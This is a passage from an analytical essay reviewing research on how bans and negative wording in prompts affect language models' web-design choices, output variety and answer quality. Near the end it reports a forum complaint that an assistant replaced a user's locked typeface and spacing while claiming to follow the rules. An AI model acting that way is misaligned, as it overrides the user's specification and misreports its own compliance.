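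Tang's results support the second explanation. The CSS Modules rule, which failed in 81% of runs, is a positive instruction ("Use CSS Modules for all styling") backed by a ban on Tailwind. Seven of the eight later bans never failed. Tang nevertheless suggests that positive constraints "appear easier to follow", because a ban requires the model to suppress something it has already begun to favour. This is a conjecture, since none of the experiments compared positive and negative versions of the same rule.

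Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with plain text in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave 13 models 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required number of words. They kept the requirement the same but changed its wording. The table shows how often some of the models produced exactly *N* words. The averages leave out two Gemini models, which gave very short answers whatever the wording.

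| Model | "Answer using exactly *N* words" | "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 67.0% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 38.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 7.7% | 10.7% |
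| Average of 11 models | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |

"Do not" lowered the average by about 10 points. Most of the loss came from smaller or older models, and the three strongest models in the table changed by only a few points in either direction. "Avoid" lowered the average by about 20 points, with large losses for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The negative word may not be responsible for that loss. In a follow-up with nine of the models, compliance was 54.9% for the original positive sentence and 33.8% for the "avoid" sentence. Another positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*", is longer than the original and puts the number at the end. It scored 36.7%, so most of the drop occurred even without negation. The double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words" did as well as the original. When the task was to produce data in a strict format,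 the order reversed, and the "avoid" version scored highest.

These sentences are also more complicated than a design ban. Following "avoid using any number of words other than eight" requires working out that eight is the only number allowed, whereas "Never use Inter" names the thing to leave out. The difference is clearest in another test, where the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Average compliance fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 44.3% with "avoid", mostly because the models left the keyword out. They responded as if the instruction had simply banned the word, and a model that makes this mistake would obey a real ban.

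Most design bans are hard to compare strictly with positive instructions, because they have no positive equivalent. "Use exactly eight words" and "do not use more or fewer than eight" are equivalent because they permit the same answers. But "never use Inter" permits hundreds of typefaces, while "use Fraunces" permits one. If "use Fraunces" works better, the cause could be the positive wording or the narrower choice.

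### The same comparison in coding agents

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested four wordings of one rule in the instruction files of real software projects. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. The researchers put each version at the end of the file and ran 86 tasks three times with it. A run counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

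| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment …" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify …" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify … without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied with any version.

Changing one sentence cut Claude Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%, which is the strongest evidence here that negative wording can hurt. For the more capable Claude Opus 5, the difference between the two versions was small enough to be chance.

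As in the word-count test, the negative version indirectly demands an action. "Never … without" requires the agent to add a comment, so the agent breaks the rule by leaving the comment out, whereas an agent told never to use Inter breaks the rule only by using it. Tsuchida and colleagues also wrote only one sentence in each style, so the low score may be due to that particular sentence rather than to prohibitions in general.

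Giving a reason for a ban, as Anthropic recommends, raised gpt-oss-120b's compliance in these tests, made no difference to Claude Opus 5's and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 22 points. All three models followed a conditional instruction less often than a direct one, even though the condition was true whenever the agent edited a function. Anthropic's current design skill relies heavily on conditions, such as using numbered markers only for a sequence, and models may overlook those rules more easily as a result.

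### When the rule opposes what the model would do anyway

Testing the other explanation requires knowing what a model does without the rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on coding tasks with the rules withheld and recorded whether the models followed them anyway. They used these results, and human judgement where the runs were inconclusive, to label rules that oppose default behaviour. They then tested 12 frontier models on 60 tasks with 25 to 35 rules each.

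Overall, the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules. Every model did worse on the rules that opposed a default, by an average of 5.8 points. That figure compares those rules with all the rules, including themselves. Since they made up about 52% of the judgements, the gap between them and the remaining rules must be about

5.8 / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 12 percentage points.

Negative rules as a group were no harder to follow than positive ones. Rules that forbade something or set a maximum failed in 20.8% of cases, and rules that required something or set a minimum failed in 23.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different rules, and the first included limits as well as bans. A language model took part in 87% of the judgements, and in an earlier check it agreed with human reviewers only 69% of the time. Among the rules that a program could check without a model,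 the gap for rules that oppose a default was 13.1 points instead of 5.8.

All 12 models obey an instruction less often when it conflicts with their defaults. Whether negative wording also reduces compliance depends on the sentence and the model, and the effect is usually small in the strongest models. Rana similarly found that a model was more likely to use a forbidden word when its initial preference for that word was stronger.

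An instruction can conflict with the entire task, as when an open-source project bans code from AI agents or requires them to hand over to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on such projects. None of them refused or handed over in any run, but they had rarely opened the file that contained the policy. When the prompt quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 refused in 10% of runs and the other three still never refused. Agents followed rules that only added a step more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in 77% of runs when the prompt quoted the disclosure rule. A design ban is easier to follow than an order to stop work, because the agent can avoid purple and still deliver the page.

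Models can also prioritize a prohibition over a requirement. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks with contradictory rules. In one type of conflict, all the models kept a prohibition and broke a requirement. In another, they followed a rule to include something concrete and broke a rule to avoid something abstract. If design instructions work the same way, models will probably follow a specific request for three pricing cards over a vague ban on "predictable layouts".

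Positive instructions may still be better for design because they specify what to do instead. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models played people with a given attitude to risk, and the attitude spread into choices that had nothing to do with risk. An instruction that only prohibited this stopped few of the cases, while one that also stated where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere stopped most of them. The instructions also differed in wording, but the added content probably explains the improvement. "Never use Inter" likewise leaves the choice of a replacement to the model.

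## What the model chooses once its first choice is banned

A model that obeys "never use Inter" still has to choose another typeface. If the prompt doesn't specify one, the model falls back on another default, which may be just as common on generated pages. Anthropic has reported this happening with fonts, and later with colours. Most of the evidence below comes from interfaces. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of pages made with and without a list of bans, so the size of the effect is unknown.

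### The arithmetic of substitution

Suppose that a model uses Inter for 60% of its pages, Space Grotesk for 20%, Playfair Display for 8%, DM Sans for 7%, and fifty other typefaces for the remaining 5%. These figures are invented. Suppose also that a ban removes Inter and leaves the relative popularity of the other typefaces unchanged. Each of them then has a new share of

new share = old share / (1 − 0.60),

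so Space Grotesk rises from 20% to 50%.

One way to measure repetition is the chance that two randomly chosen pages use the same typeface, which is the sum of the squared shares. Before the ban it is

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.07² ≈ 0.41.

The fifty rare typefaces add almost nothing. Dividing 1 by this chance gives 2.4, the number of equally common typefaces that would produce the same amount of repetition. The table shows what happens as the list of bans grows.

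| Banned so far | Space Grotesk | Playfair Display | DM Sans | Fifty others | Chance that two pages match | Equally common typefaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Inter | 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Also Space Grotesk | – | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Also Playfair Display | – | – | 58% | 42% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Also DM Sans | – | – | – | 100% | 0.02 | 50 |

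The first ban changes the typeface on 60% of the pages but reduces repetition by only about a fifth. The third ban increases repetition, because DM Sans is then much more common than any other remaining typeface. Only the fourth ban reduces repetition a lot, and only because the list in this example ends with fifty equally common typefaces. A real model probably uses some of its rare typefaces more often than others.

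A single ban can also make pages more alike. If the model had used Inter for half its pages and Space Grotesk for 45%, banning Inter would raise the chance that two pages share a font from 0.45 to 0.81, assuming the remaining fonts kept their relative shares.

All of this assumes that a ban removes one option and changes nothing else. That would be roughly true if software blocked the word "Inter" when the model chose a typeface. A written ban can do more, because the model reads it before planning the page. The model may infer from "never use Inter" that the user wants something unusual, and avoid DM Sans and other plain typefaces as well. If it chooses a serif instead, the colours and layout that usually accompany serifs become more likely. Anthropic noticed something similar in November 2025, when a prompt that dealt only with typography seemed to improve other parts of the design. A model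 could also choose the typeface most similar to Inter, or use Inter anyway. In each of these cases, the shares in the table would be wrong, and repetition could be higher or lower.

### Was it the ban or the example?

In the November post, Anthropic said the closing lines of its general design prompt were meant to stop Claude from "converging to a different local maximum", which here means another choice that the model strongly favours once its usual favourite is unavailable. Anthropic's example was the typeface Space Grotesk.

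But Anthropic's typography prompt, in the same post, recommends Space Grotesk for pages with a "code aesthetic", and the version from three weeks earlier also recommended it. Claude might have chosen Space Grotesk because it was its next preference after Inter, or because a prompt suggested it. Anthropic doesn't specify which prompt Claude had received when it converged on Space Grotesk.

The *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark* suggests which fonts Claude chooses when a prompt neither bans nor recommends any. Claude made the benchmark's ten pages, including a coffee shop's landing page, a settings page and a fitness dashboard, from prompts that specified only the type of page. Inter appeared on eight of them. The coffee shop's page used DM Sans, and an admin panel used Outfit. Space Grotesk appeared only as an accent, on 40 page elements compared with 1,684 for Inter.

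Claude sometimes used Space Grotesk unprompted, but on these pages it was far from the second choice. If the ban had only removed Inter, Claude would have been more likely to replace it with Outfit or DM Sans. This suggests that Claude chose Space Grotesk because it was recommended, or because the instruction to be distinctive made Claude reconsider the whole design. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only ten pages, and they date from 2026, so a different version of Claude may have made them.

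The recommendation can't easily explain everything either, because Anthropic recommended nine typefaces and complained about only one. When Fortier and colleagues trained a small model on example metaphors, one extra example greatly strengthened an image the model already favoured, while one odd example had no visible effect. If examples in a prompt work in a similar way, recommending nine typefaces would mostly promote the ones Claude already tended to use. The ban and the recommendation may both have contributed.

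An experiment could separate the effects of the ban and the recommendations with four sets of a hundred pages: one with no font instructions, one with the ban, one with the recommendations, and one with both. If Space Grotesk became common under the ban alone, the recommendation would not be needed to explain it. The pages would also show whether the ban made the typefaces more varied.

### House styles

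In its current guide to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's cream and terracotta look a "consistent default house style", which also appears in slide decks. Anthropic says the look suits editorial, hospitality and portfolio work but is a poor fit for dashboards, developer tools, finance, healthcare and business software.

Anthropic calls the model's default cream palette persistent and warns that "don't use cream" tends to bring in "a different fixed palette". This suggests that one substitute dominates the model's remaining choices, as Space Grotesk did in the example where it started at 45%. If so, pages made under the ban could look as alike as the cream ones did. Anthropic doesn't identify the new palette or give any figures.

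The guide gives the same warning about "make it clean and minimal", so the negative wording is probably not the main cause. Both instructions let the model choose the palette, whereas the guide's two remedies settle the palette before the model writes any code. One remedy is to have the model propose four design directions. Anthropic recommends this to developers who previously relied on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, to get varied designs.

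These statements may not apply to the newest models. Anthropic's index to its prompting guides lists design defaults as a topic for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The later models may have weaker defaults, or Anthropic may not have documented theirs. The current design skill still lists cream and terracotta first among the signs of AI design.

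Unlike "don't use cream", the skill also covers likely substitutes. Anthropic lists several default looks together, which is like banning the first few typefaces in the invented example at once. OpenAI does the same with the palettes it restricts for GPT-5.5. In both cases, the result depends on which unlisted option the model is most likely to choose.

### Why ban lists keep growing

Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude models of autumn 2025 included a sample design prompt that asked for Inter in the headings, system fonts in the text, and a card-based layout. Within weeks, the company was publishing prompts that banned both Inter and system fonts.

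Many of the typefaces that people recommended in place of Inter have since joined it on lists of typefaces to avoid. Fraunces was on Claude Design's list by April 2026, when the tool gave Valiukas Instrument Serif for his surf-retreat site. Such lists have also spread to community skills and differ considerably, as two undated examples show. *Frontend Design Skill* bans Inter, discourages Space Grotesk and Playfair Display, and recommends 21 typefaces from categories it describes as underused. *Frontend UI Typography Reviewer* has a list of 19 "reflex fonts", though some entries cover a whole family.

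| Typeface | Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Design, April 2026 | *Frontend Design Skill* | *Frontend UI Typography Reviewer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Space Grotesk | Recommended in one prompt, discouraged in another | Not listed | Discouraged | Banned |
| Playfair Display | Recommended | Not listed | Discouraged | Banned |
| Fraunces | Dropped after a recommendation in October | Banned | Recommended | Banned |
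| Newsreader | Recommended | Not listed | Recommended | Banned |
| Instrument Serif | Not mentioned | Chosen for the surf-retreat site | Recommended | Banned |
| JetBrains Mono | Recommended | Chosen for the surf-retreat site | Recommended | Not listed |

The reviewer's list includes five of Anthropic's nine recommendations from November 2025 and nine of the 21 typefaces in *Frontend Design Skill*. An agent with both community skills installed could choose Fraunces under one and then report it as a fault under the other.

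The reviewer skill also has a rule against replacing one reflex font with another. Before choosing a replacement, the model must describe the brand in three concrete words and list the three typefaces it would choose by habit. It then looks through the catalogues of independent type foundries with a physical object in mind, such as a 1970s computer manual or a hand-painted sign. This list extends the ban to the model's second and third preferences, including any the skill's author didn't think of. Like the self-check in Anthropic's rewritten skill, the rule depends on the model predicting its own habits.

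A ban that works well for one person may work less well once many people use it. In the invented example, suppose that one user bans Inter while everyone else keeps the default. The chance that this user's page matches another randomly chosen page is

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.175 × 0.07 ≈ 0.13,

compared with 0.41 without the ban. If everyone adopts the same ban, the chance rises to 0.32. Most of the benefit came from other people continuing to use Inter.

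Design skills spread this way. Paul Bakaus built his design skill, Impeccable, by extending Anthropic's. In Latent Space's *Skill engineering and the case against one-shot AI design*, he says that most models and skills converge in one direction, and that if everybody uses the same design skill, "everything ends up looking the same". This would apply to shared recommendations as well as shared bans.

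### A rule about pages the model cannot see

In its original design skill, Anthropic tried to prevent substitution in general, instead of one typeface at a time, by telling the model never to converge on common choices across generations. Justin Wetch criticised this rule because a model cannot obey it without seeing its other pages.

Wetch is right that the model cannot check its own compliance, but it doesn't strictly need memory to produce varied pages. If every run picked one of fifty suitable typefaces at random, only 2% of pairs would match, even though no run knew about any other. The rule lacks a way to make the choice more random. Every run receives the same sentence, which shifts the probabilities in the same direction each time, so the pages may all be unusual in the same way.

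Community skills contain similar rules. The "most critical" rules in Agent Skills' *Designing Beautiful Frontends* are that no two designs should look the same, the fonts should be different every time, and the model should never reuse a palette.

*Frontend Design Skill* comes closer to something a model could do. It tells the model to randomly vary at least three of five features: light or dark mode, font category, navigation position, density and texture. The options it lists make 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 240 combinations, so if a model chose all five at random, two pages would rarely match on all of them. A language model's attempts at random choice are subject to the same biases as its other choices, but an agent that can run code could have a program draw the numbers. The skill also tells the model to alternate between light and dark from one run to the next, which again requires memory of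 the previous run.

Anthropic's rewritten skill suggests that the model keep notes, which partly answers Wetch. Notes can stop a model from giving one user the same design twice, but they can't show what it is making for everyone else, and the common look of AI-generated pages comes from the designs made for all users.

Seeing varied examples may also not be enough for a model to produce variety. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) tested this with plain text in *Mine, Sample, Render*. They had GPT-5-mini write weather reports from a year of real records for ten cities. They then asked for new reports and measured what share of the combinations of conditions that occurred the following year appeared in them. The new reports covered 21% of the combinations when the model had only a prompt, 24% when it could read all the earlier reports, and 68% when software drew the conditions from the collection's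 statistics and told the model which to use.

A designer's notes might work better than the examples the model was given in that experiment, because the notes would list things to avoid. But the result suggests that a model can have a full record of varied examples in its context and still write mostly the typical case.

### What the measurements show

*SoftwareGym* (2026) measures what happens when a model is asked for varied interface designs. The project generates artificial software in which AI agents can practise using a computer, and needs many different layouts. The researchers compared two ways of planning them, with ten plans for each of twelve categories of software. In the simple version, they told the model only that the ten final layouts should differ. In the full version, the system first generated distinct design directions and then assigned each to an independent designer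 agent.

To compare two plans, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one plan's hierarchy of page elements into the other's, adjusted for size. Identical hierarchies score 0. The average score for all pairs within a category was 4.9 with the simple instruction and 83.6 with the assigned directions. With the simple instruction, no two files were identical, but every category had at least one pair of plans with the same underlying layout.

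In this test, the instruction to differ covered a single set of ten designs, which should be easier to follow than a rule about unknown pages in other conversations, but it still had little effect on structure. The simple version didn't list any banned layouts, so the test doesn't show how much such a list would have helped.

Triaridis and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 a hundred requests, each with text and images, and generated ten finished web pages per request. They scored each set of ten with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. The score here ranges from 1 for ten identical pages to 10 for ten completely different ones.

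With the plain request, GPT-5.5 made ten pages that had only as much variety as 2.4 completely different pages in appearance and 2.2 in structure. When the researchers also gave it design attributes drawn at random from the statistics of a large collection of web pages, these scores rose to 4.1 and 4.0. Kimi K2.6's scores rose from 3.2 to 4.1 in appearance and from 2.4 to 3.8 in structure. Attributes drawn from a smaller but more realistic collection produced smaller gains and hardly changed Kimi's appearance score. Both models can therefore produce more varied pages than they normally do, but even their best scores are far below ten.

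A third study comes closest to testing a category ban, although its instruction was given to people rather than to a model. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), 73 graduate students each built a website for a different real business with Lovable, a tool that generates sites from conversation. The grading rules rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics", so the students had a reason to steer the tool away from its defaults. They could refine the results as often as they liked.

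The researchers used an image-recognition model to compare images of the homepages, then grouped similar pages. Six groups contained 64 of the 73 sites, or 88%. Other reasonable settings gave between three and twelve groups, so the exact number of groups doesn't mean much. On a similarity scale where identical pages score 100, the average pair of sites scored 23, but the median site scored 49 with its closest match.

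Recordings of nine students suggest one reason. The students sometimes said aloud what they wanted but left it out of the prompt, so the tool made the choice. Their 440 spoken verdicts on the results were mostly brief remarks such as "good" or "cute", and originality came up in only 3.4% of them.

The study shows that people can set out to avoid the generic look and still produce groups of similar sites. It can't show whether the instruction helped, because no comparable students built sites without that instruction. It also has no sites designed without AI for comparison. Rusia and colleagues had human designs for comparison, but gave the models no bans.

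### Whether repetition matters to the user

Someone who asks for a web page usually wants one good page and doesn't much care how varied the model's pages are across all its users. If a user bans Inter because it doesn't suit the brand, and the model chooses a readable typeface that does, the ban has worked for that user, even if thousands of other pages use that typeface too.

A common look may have advantages. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people liked typical designs more at first sight and preferred unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Many visitors see a small company's website once. Among the 58 student builders surveyed, those with more typical sites were not detectably less satisfied with them and did not rate their quality lower. But the students could not see the whole collection, so they could not easily tell how typical their own sites were, and the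 survey didn't ask the businesses' customers.

Triaridis and colleagues argue that variety matters even to a person who needs a single page. Asking for one good page, they write, does not mean "make it look like everyone else's", and a page can be coherent and correct while still looking obviously AI-generated. If a user bans Inter to avoid that look, whether the ban works depends on what other people's pages look like. A serif might have worked in 2025. By the time WIRED wrote about serifs as a sign of AI, some people were already calling the style "tasteslop".

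Both views can be right about the surf-retreat site. Its serif headlines and terracotta accents belong to the style Anthropic considers suitable for hospitality, so the owner may have received a good design. But a company planning its staff retreat could compare several such sites and struggle to remember which was which.

The substitute can also be worse for the individual user. Inter is a reasonable choice for a hospital's dashboard, where staff need to read small labels and numbers quickly. If a ban on Inter leads the model to use its usual cream background and high-contrast serifs, the hospital gets a style that Anthropic considers a poor fit for healthcare and dashboards.

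## What prohibitions cost in the quality of the output

Besides bringing in a poor substitute, a ban can damage parts of the output that it doesn't mention. The most direct evidence comes from plain text. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial bans, such as "Do not use any commas", to ordinary questions. The models usually obeyed, but they left out much of what they would otherwise have written, which the researchers call response collapse.

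### Shorter answers under trivial bans

The 40 questions asked for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. Six of the eight bans each covered one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or five linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. A judge model compared the answers with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

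| Model | Loss of comprehensiveness under a ban | Pairs in which the unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 99.7% |

Asked how vaccines work, Qwen2.5 wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When it could not use "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

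Ten people with graduate-level scientific or technical education also compared 960 pairs of answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers were restricted. They rated the restricted answers lower for comprehensiveness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen2.5, close to the judge's figures. Ratings for content fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for conciseness and readability, so the raters were not simply rewarding length or tidy formatting.

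The researchers also used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in unrestricted answers to eight of the questions and check which of them appeared in the restricted answers. Only 49.8% did. This figure probably overstates the loss, and the ratings are a better guide to its size, because a model that answers the same question twice will choose somewhat different facts each time. The researchers don't report how many claims two unrestricted answers share. When Mistral could not use lists, its answers were slightly longer than the originals and the judge found them almost as comprehensive, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims.

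The next table shows the loss of comprehensiveness for five of the bans.

| Ban | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 23.5% | 31.0% | 71.0% |
| The word "the" | 20.4% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| Semicolons | 12.8% | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| Five linking words | 16.0% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Lists | 2.8% | 16.8% | 18.4% |

Commas and "the" are hard to avoid in English, but anyone can write a long answer without semicolons or "furthermore", so the difficulty of avoiding a banned item can't fully explain the loss of quality. Banning the typeface Inter could therefore also lower the quality of a design, even though Inter is easy to avoid.

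Instructions that companies might use had similar effects on the two models that received them. A ban on openers such as "Certainly!" reduced comprehensiveness by 18% in Llama 3.1 8B and 40% in Qwen2.5, whose average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. A demand for a formal, professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13% and 20%, respectively.

### Models before and after instruction training

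The same bans had little consistent effect on raw models, which have had no post-training. Comprehensiveness fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, but rose by 7% for Qwen. The unrestricted answer won 45% to 59% of the pairs, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction training causes the collapse. On their account, a trained model learns a few templates for good answers, such as a bold title followed by numbered steps. If a ban blocks something the template needs, the model has no other plan for a thorough answer and writes a minimal one.

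The raw models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the trained models. Under the bans, the trained Llama still averaged 6.6, slightly above the raw Llama's unrestricted 6.4, although scores from different pairings are only roughly comparable. Qwen is better evidence for the researchers' account, because the trained model's score fell to 4.7, well below the raw model's 5.8.

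The template explanation works better for lists and colons than for semicolons, which few templates need. A model might instead treat any added style instruction as a sign that the user wants something plain and short. Adding a harmless requirement, such as "use commas where appropriate", would have tested this, but the experiment had no such condition.

### Evidence that the failure lies in planning

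The models may have been unable to write a long answer under the ban, or they may have been able to but did not plan one. To find out, the researchers had three models answer ten of the questions freely, then rewrite each answer to comply with a ban on either commas or "the".

| Model | Length kept when the ban comes with the question | Length kept when the model rewrites a free answer |
|---|---|---|
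| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen2.5 could evidently write a full answer under a ban on the word "the". Its rewritten answer about vaccines avoided the word and still had 323 words and all seven steps. It had more trouble when commas were banned, and those rewrites kept only 40% of the original length.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive and the original prompt did not, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. Second, the percentages measure length, which is only a rough guide to content.

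A second test used the model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it had written anything. From that state, a simple statistical model predicted the length of the answer. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared errors from always guessing the average length),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Across five trained models R² was between 0.51 and 0.94, and for the two raw models it was below zero. The researchers interpret this as a decision to answer briefly that the model makes before the first word.

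This evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of the prompts had no ban and two thirds had one, so a predictor that only detected the presence of a ban would already do well. Suppose unrestricted answers average 600 words and restricted ones 200, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each group (invented figures). The difference between the groups contributes a variance of

(1/3) × (2/3) × 400² ≈ 35,600,

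and the variation within them adds 10,000. Detecting the ban alone would then give an R² of 35,600 / 45,600 ≈ 0.78. If restricted answers averaged 450 words, it would give only 0.33. R² should therefore be high wherever a ban shortens answers a lot, which is the pattern that the researchers found. It shows that the ban affects length, which was already clear, but not that the model has made a plan.

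Llama typically began with a bold title when unrestricted, but it began with a plain sentence under a ban. Across the three models, the ban substantially changed the next-word probabilities within the first three tokens. This and the rewriting experiment make a planning failure the most likely explanation for Llama and Mistral. For Qwen2.5, some difficulty writing without commas seems to have contributed as well.

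### Why judging one answer at a time hides the loss

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss was 3.5% when a judge model rated each answer separately. It was 23.4% when the same model compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. For the ban on lists, the separate ratings showed no loss, while the side-by-side comparisons showed a loss of 12.9%.

A judge who sees only a short answer can't tell what the model left out, even if every sentence is accurate and clear. The 55-word answer about vaccines is a reasonable summary, and its shortcomings are obvious only beside the seven-step version.

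Some of the gap may come from the judge's instructions. When rating answers separately, the judge scored informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and a brief answer doesn't necessarily lose points for clarity. When comparing answers, it scored comprehensiveness and usefulness, and was told to "be discriminating" and use the full scale. Seeing two answers together may also exaggerate the difference between them. The human ratings can't settle this, because the raters also compared pairs.

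Like the judge with one answer, someone who adds "no Inter" to a prompt and looks at one page can see the new typeface but not the price comparison that the model would have included without the ban. Running the same request with and without the ban makes such losses easier to notice, though it takes several pages of each kind to separate the ban's effect from ordinary variation.

### Newer models and code

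All seven models in the collapse experiment are small or fairly old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the frontier models of late 2026. Related experiments suggest that stronger models lose less quality but still lose some.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks a model had already solved and derived five constraints from each successful answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then gave the model the same tasks with those constraints added. The constraints should have made no difference, because the model could have succeeded by repeating its first answer.

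Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved before. Constraints did not cause all of these losses. When the researchers merely reworded the maths problems at greater length, six smaller models failed 2% to 7% of them, so a change of wording might explain Claude's 3.3% loss in maths. In those six models, adding constraints caused larger losses than rewording did.

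Keyword constraints harmed code the most. With one such constraint, the smaller models kept an average of 70% of their successes, compared with 87% for a constraint on structure. Keyword constraints could require a word or exclude one, and the results don't separate the two. The excluded words were ones the model had not used anyway. Banning typefaces that a model would never choose might therefore make the output worse, even though such bans are easy to obey.

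*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that how much a constraint reduces accuracy depends on how close the task is to the limit of a model's ability. The models had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, which is more demanding than a word ban. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the constraint, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached its length limit. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems. As in the collapse experiment, letting the weaker models reason freely before formatting the answer recovered most of the loss.

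*SciMIF* (2026) found a similar loss in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which was generally less accurate on science questions when the prompt also contained constraints. *The Format Tax* (2026), however, found that recent closed models were largely unaffected by format requirements, while every open-weight model in the study did worse at reasoning and writing. Most of the decline came from requesting the format in the prompt, and little from the software that enforced it. Having the models reason at length before answering recovered most of the lost accuracy.

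The collapse experiment offers a little evidence about code. On a standard set of test questions that included programming, three of the bans made Llama 3.1 8B's coding answers 16% less comprehensive and Qwen2.5's 48% less. The judge rated how thorough the answers were, not whether the code worked.

No study seems to have measured how a design ban affects the rest of an interface. Tang checked whether generated interfaces obeyed the rules, but not whether the rules made the interfaces worse. Rusia and colleagues' checklist of what each page must contain could be used to test this. Running their briefs with and without a list of bans would show whether the bans lead models to omit required items, such as the purchase price on a mortgage form.

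Until someone tests this, the best guess is that banning one typeface does little harm to a strong model's output. The model can change a font name without changing the rest of its plan, and current agents usually reason before they write. Banning cards is riskier because cards often organise the whole page. A weaker model that can't use cards might write a shorter page.

### Anthropic's contrary observation

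Anthropic reported that its November 2025 typography prompt "seems to encourage the model to improve other aspects of the design". It also wrote that targeted language about design is enough to make a model think more critically about its choices.

Both findings can be right. "Do not use any commas" includes nothing that would lead a model to write a better answer. Anthropic's prompt opens with the claim that typography "instantly signals quality", then recommends typefaces and strong contrasts in size, so the model may treat the prompt as a request for a more ambitious page. If so, the improvement came from the whole prompt, and "never use Inter" alone might not produce it.

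Anthropic's screenshots at least allow a side-by-side comparison, but a striking page could still have less information or work less well.

### The user's own typeface

A model can replace a typeface that the user has chosen. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Critical Inconsistency Issues and Design System Policy Overrides*, describes a project with a locked design that specified the typeface Saira Medium, exact colours and fixed dimensions. The user reports that the assistant kept switching to Lexend and changing the spacing while claiming to follow the rules. The user blames the assistant's presets, so the complaint is not evidence that bans cause models to override brand typefaces.

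A ban without an exception, like the one on Inter in Anthropic's original skill, could plausibly do the same to a company that uses Inter. The current skill gives the brief precedence, but that may not help if the typeface appears only in a separate brand guide that nobody mentions in the request.

Asking the user for context first would help. stuffbucket's *design-frontend*, a community skill, requires the model to confirm the audience, the uses and the brand's personality before any design work. The required context does not include the brand's typeface, however, so a user could tell the model that a bank wants to seem "trustworthy" without mentioning that it already uses Inter.

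### Loading speed

A ban on system fonts can slow a page down, because system fonts are already on the visitor's device and the browser has to download most others. Replacing Inter with Fraunces usually adds no download, because Inter has to be downloaded too.

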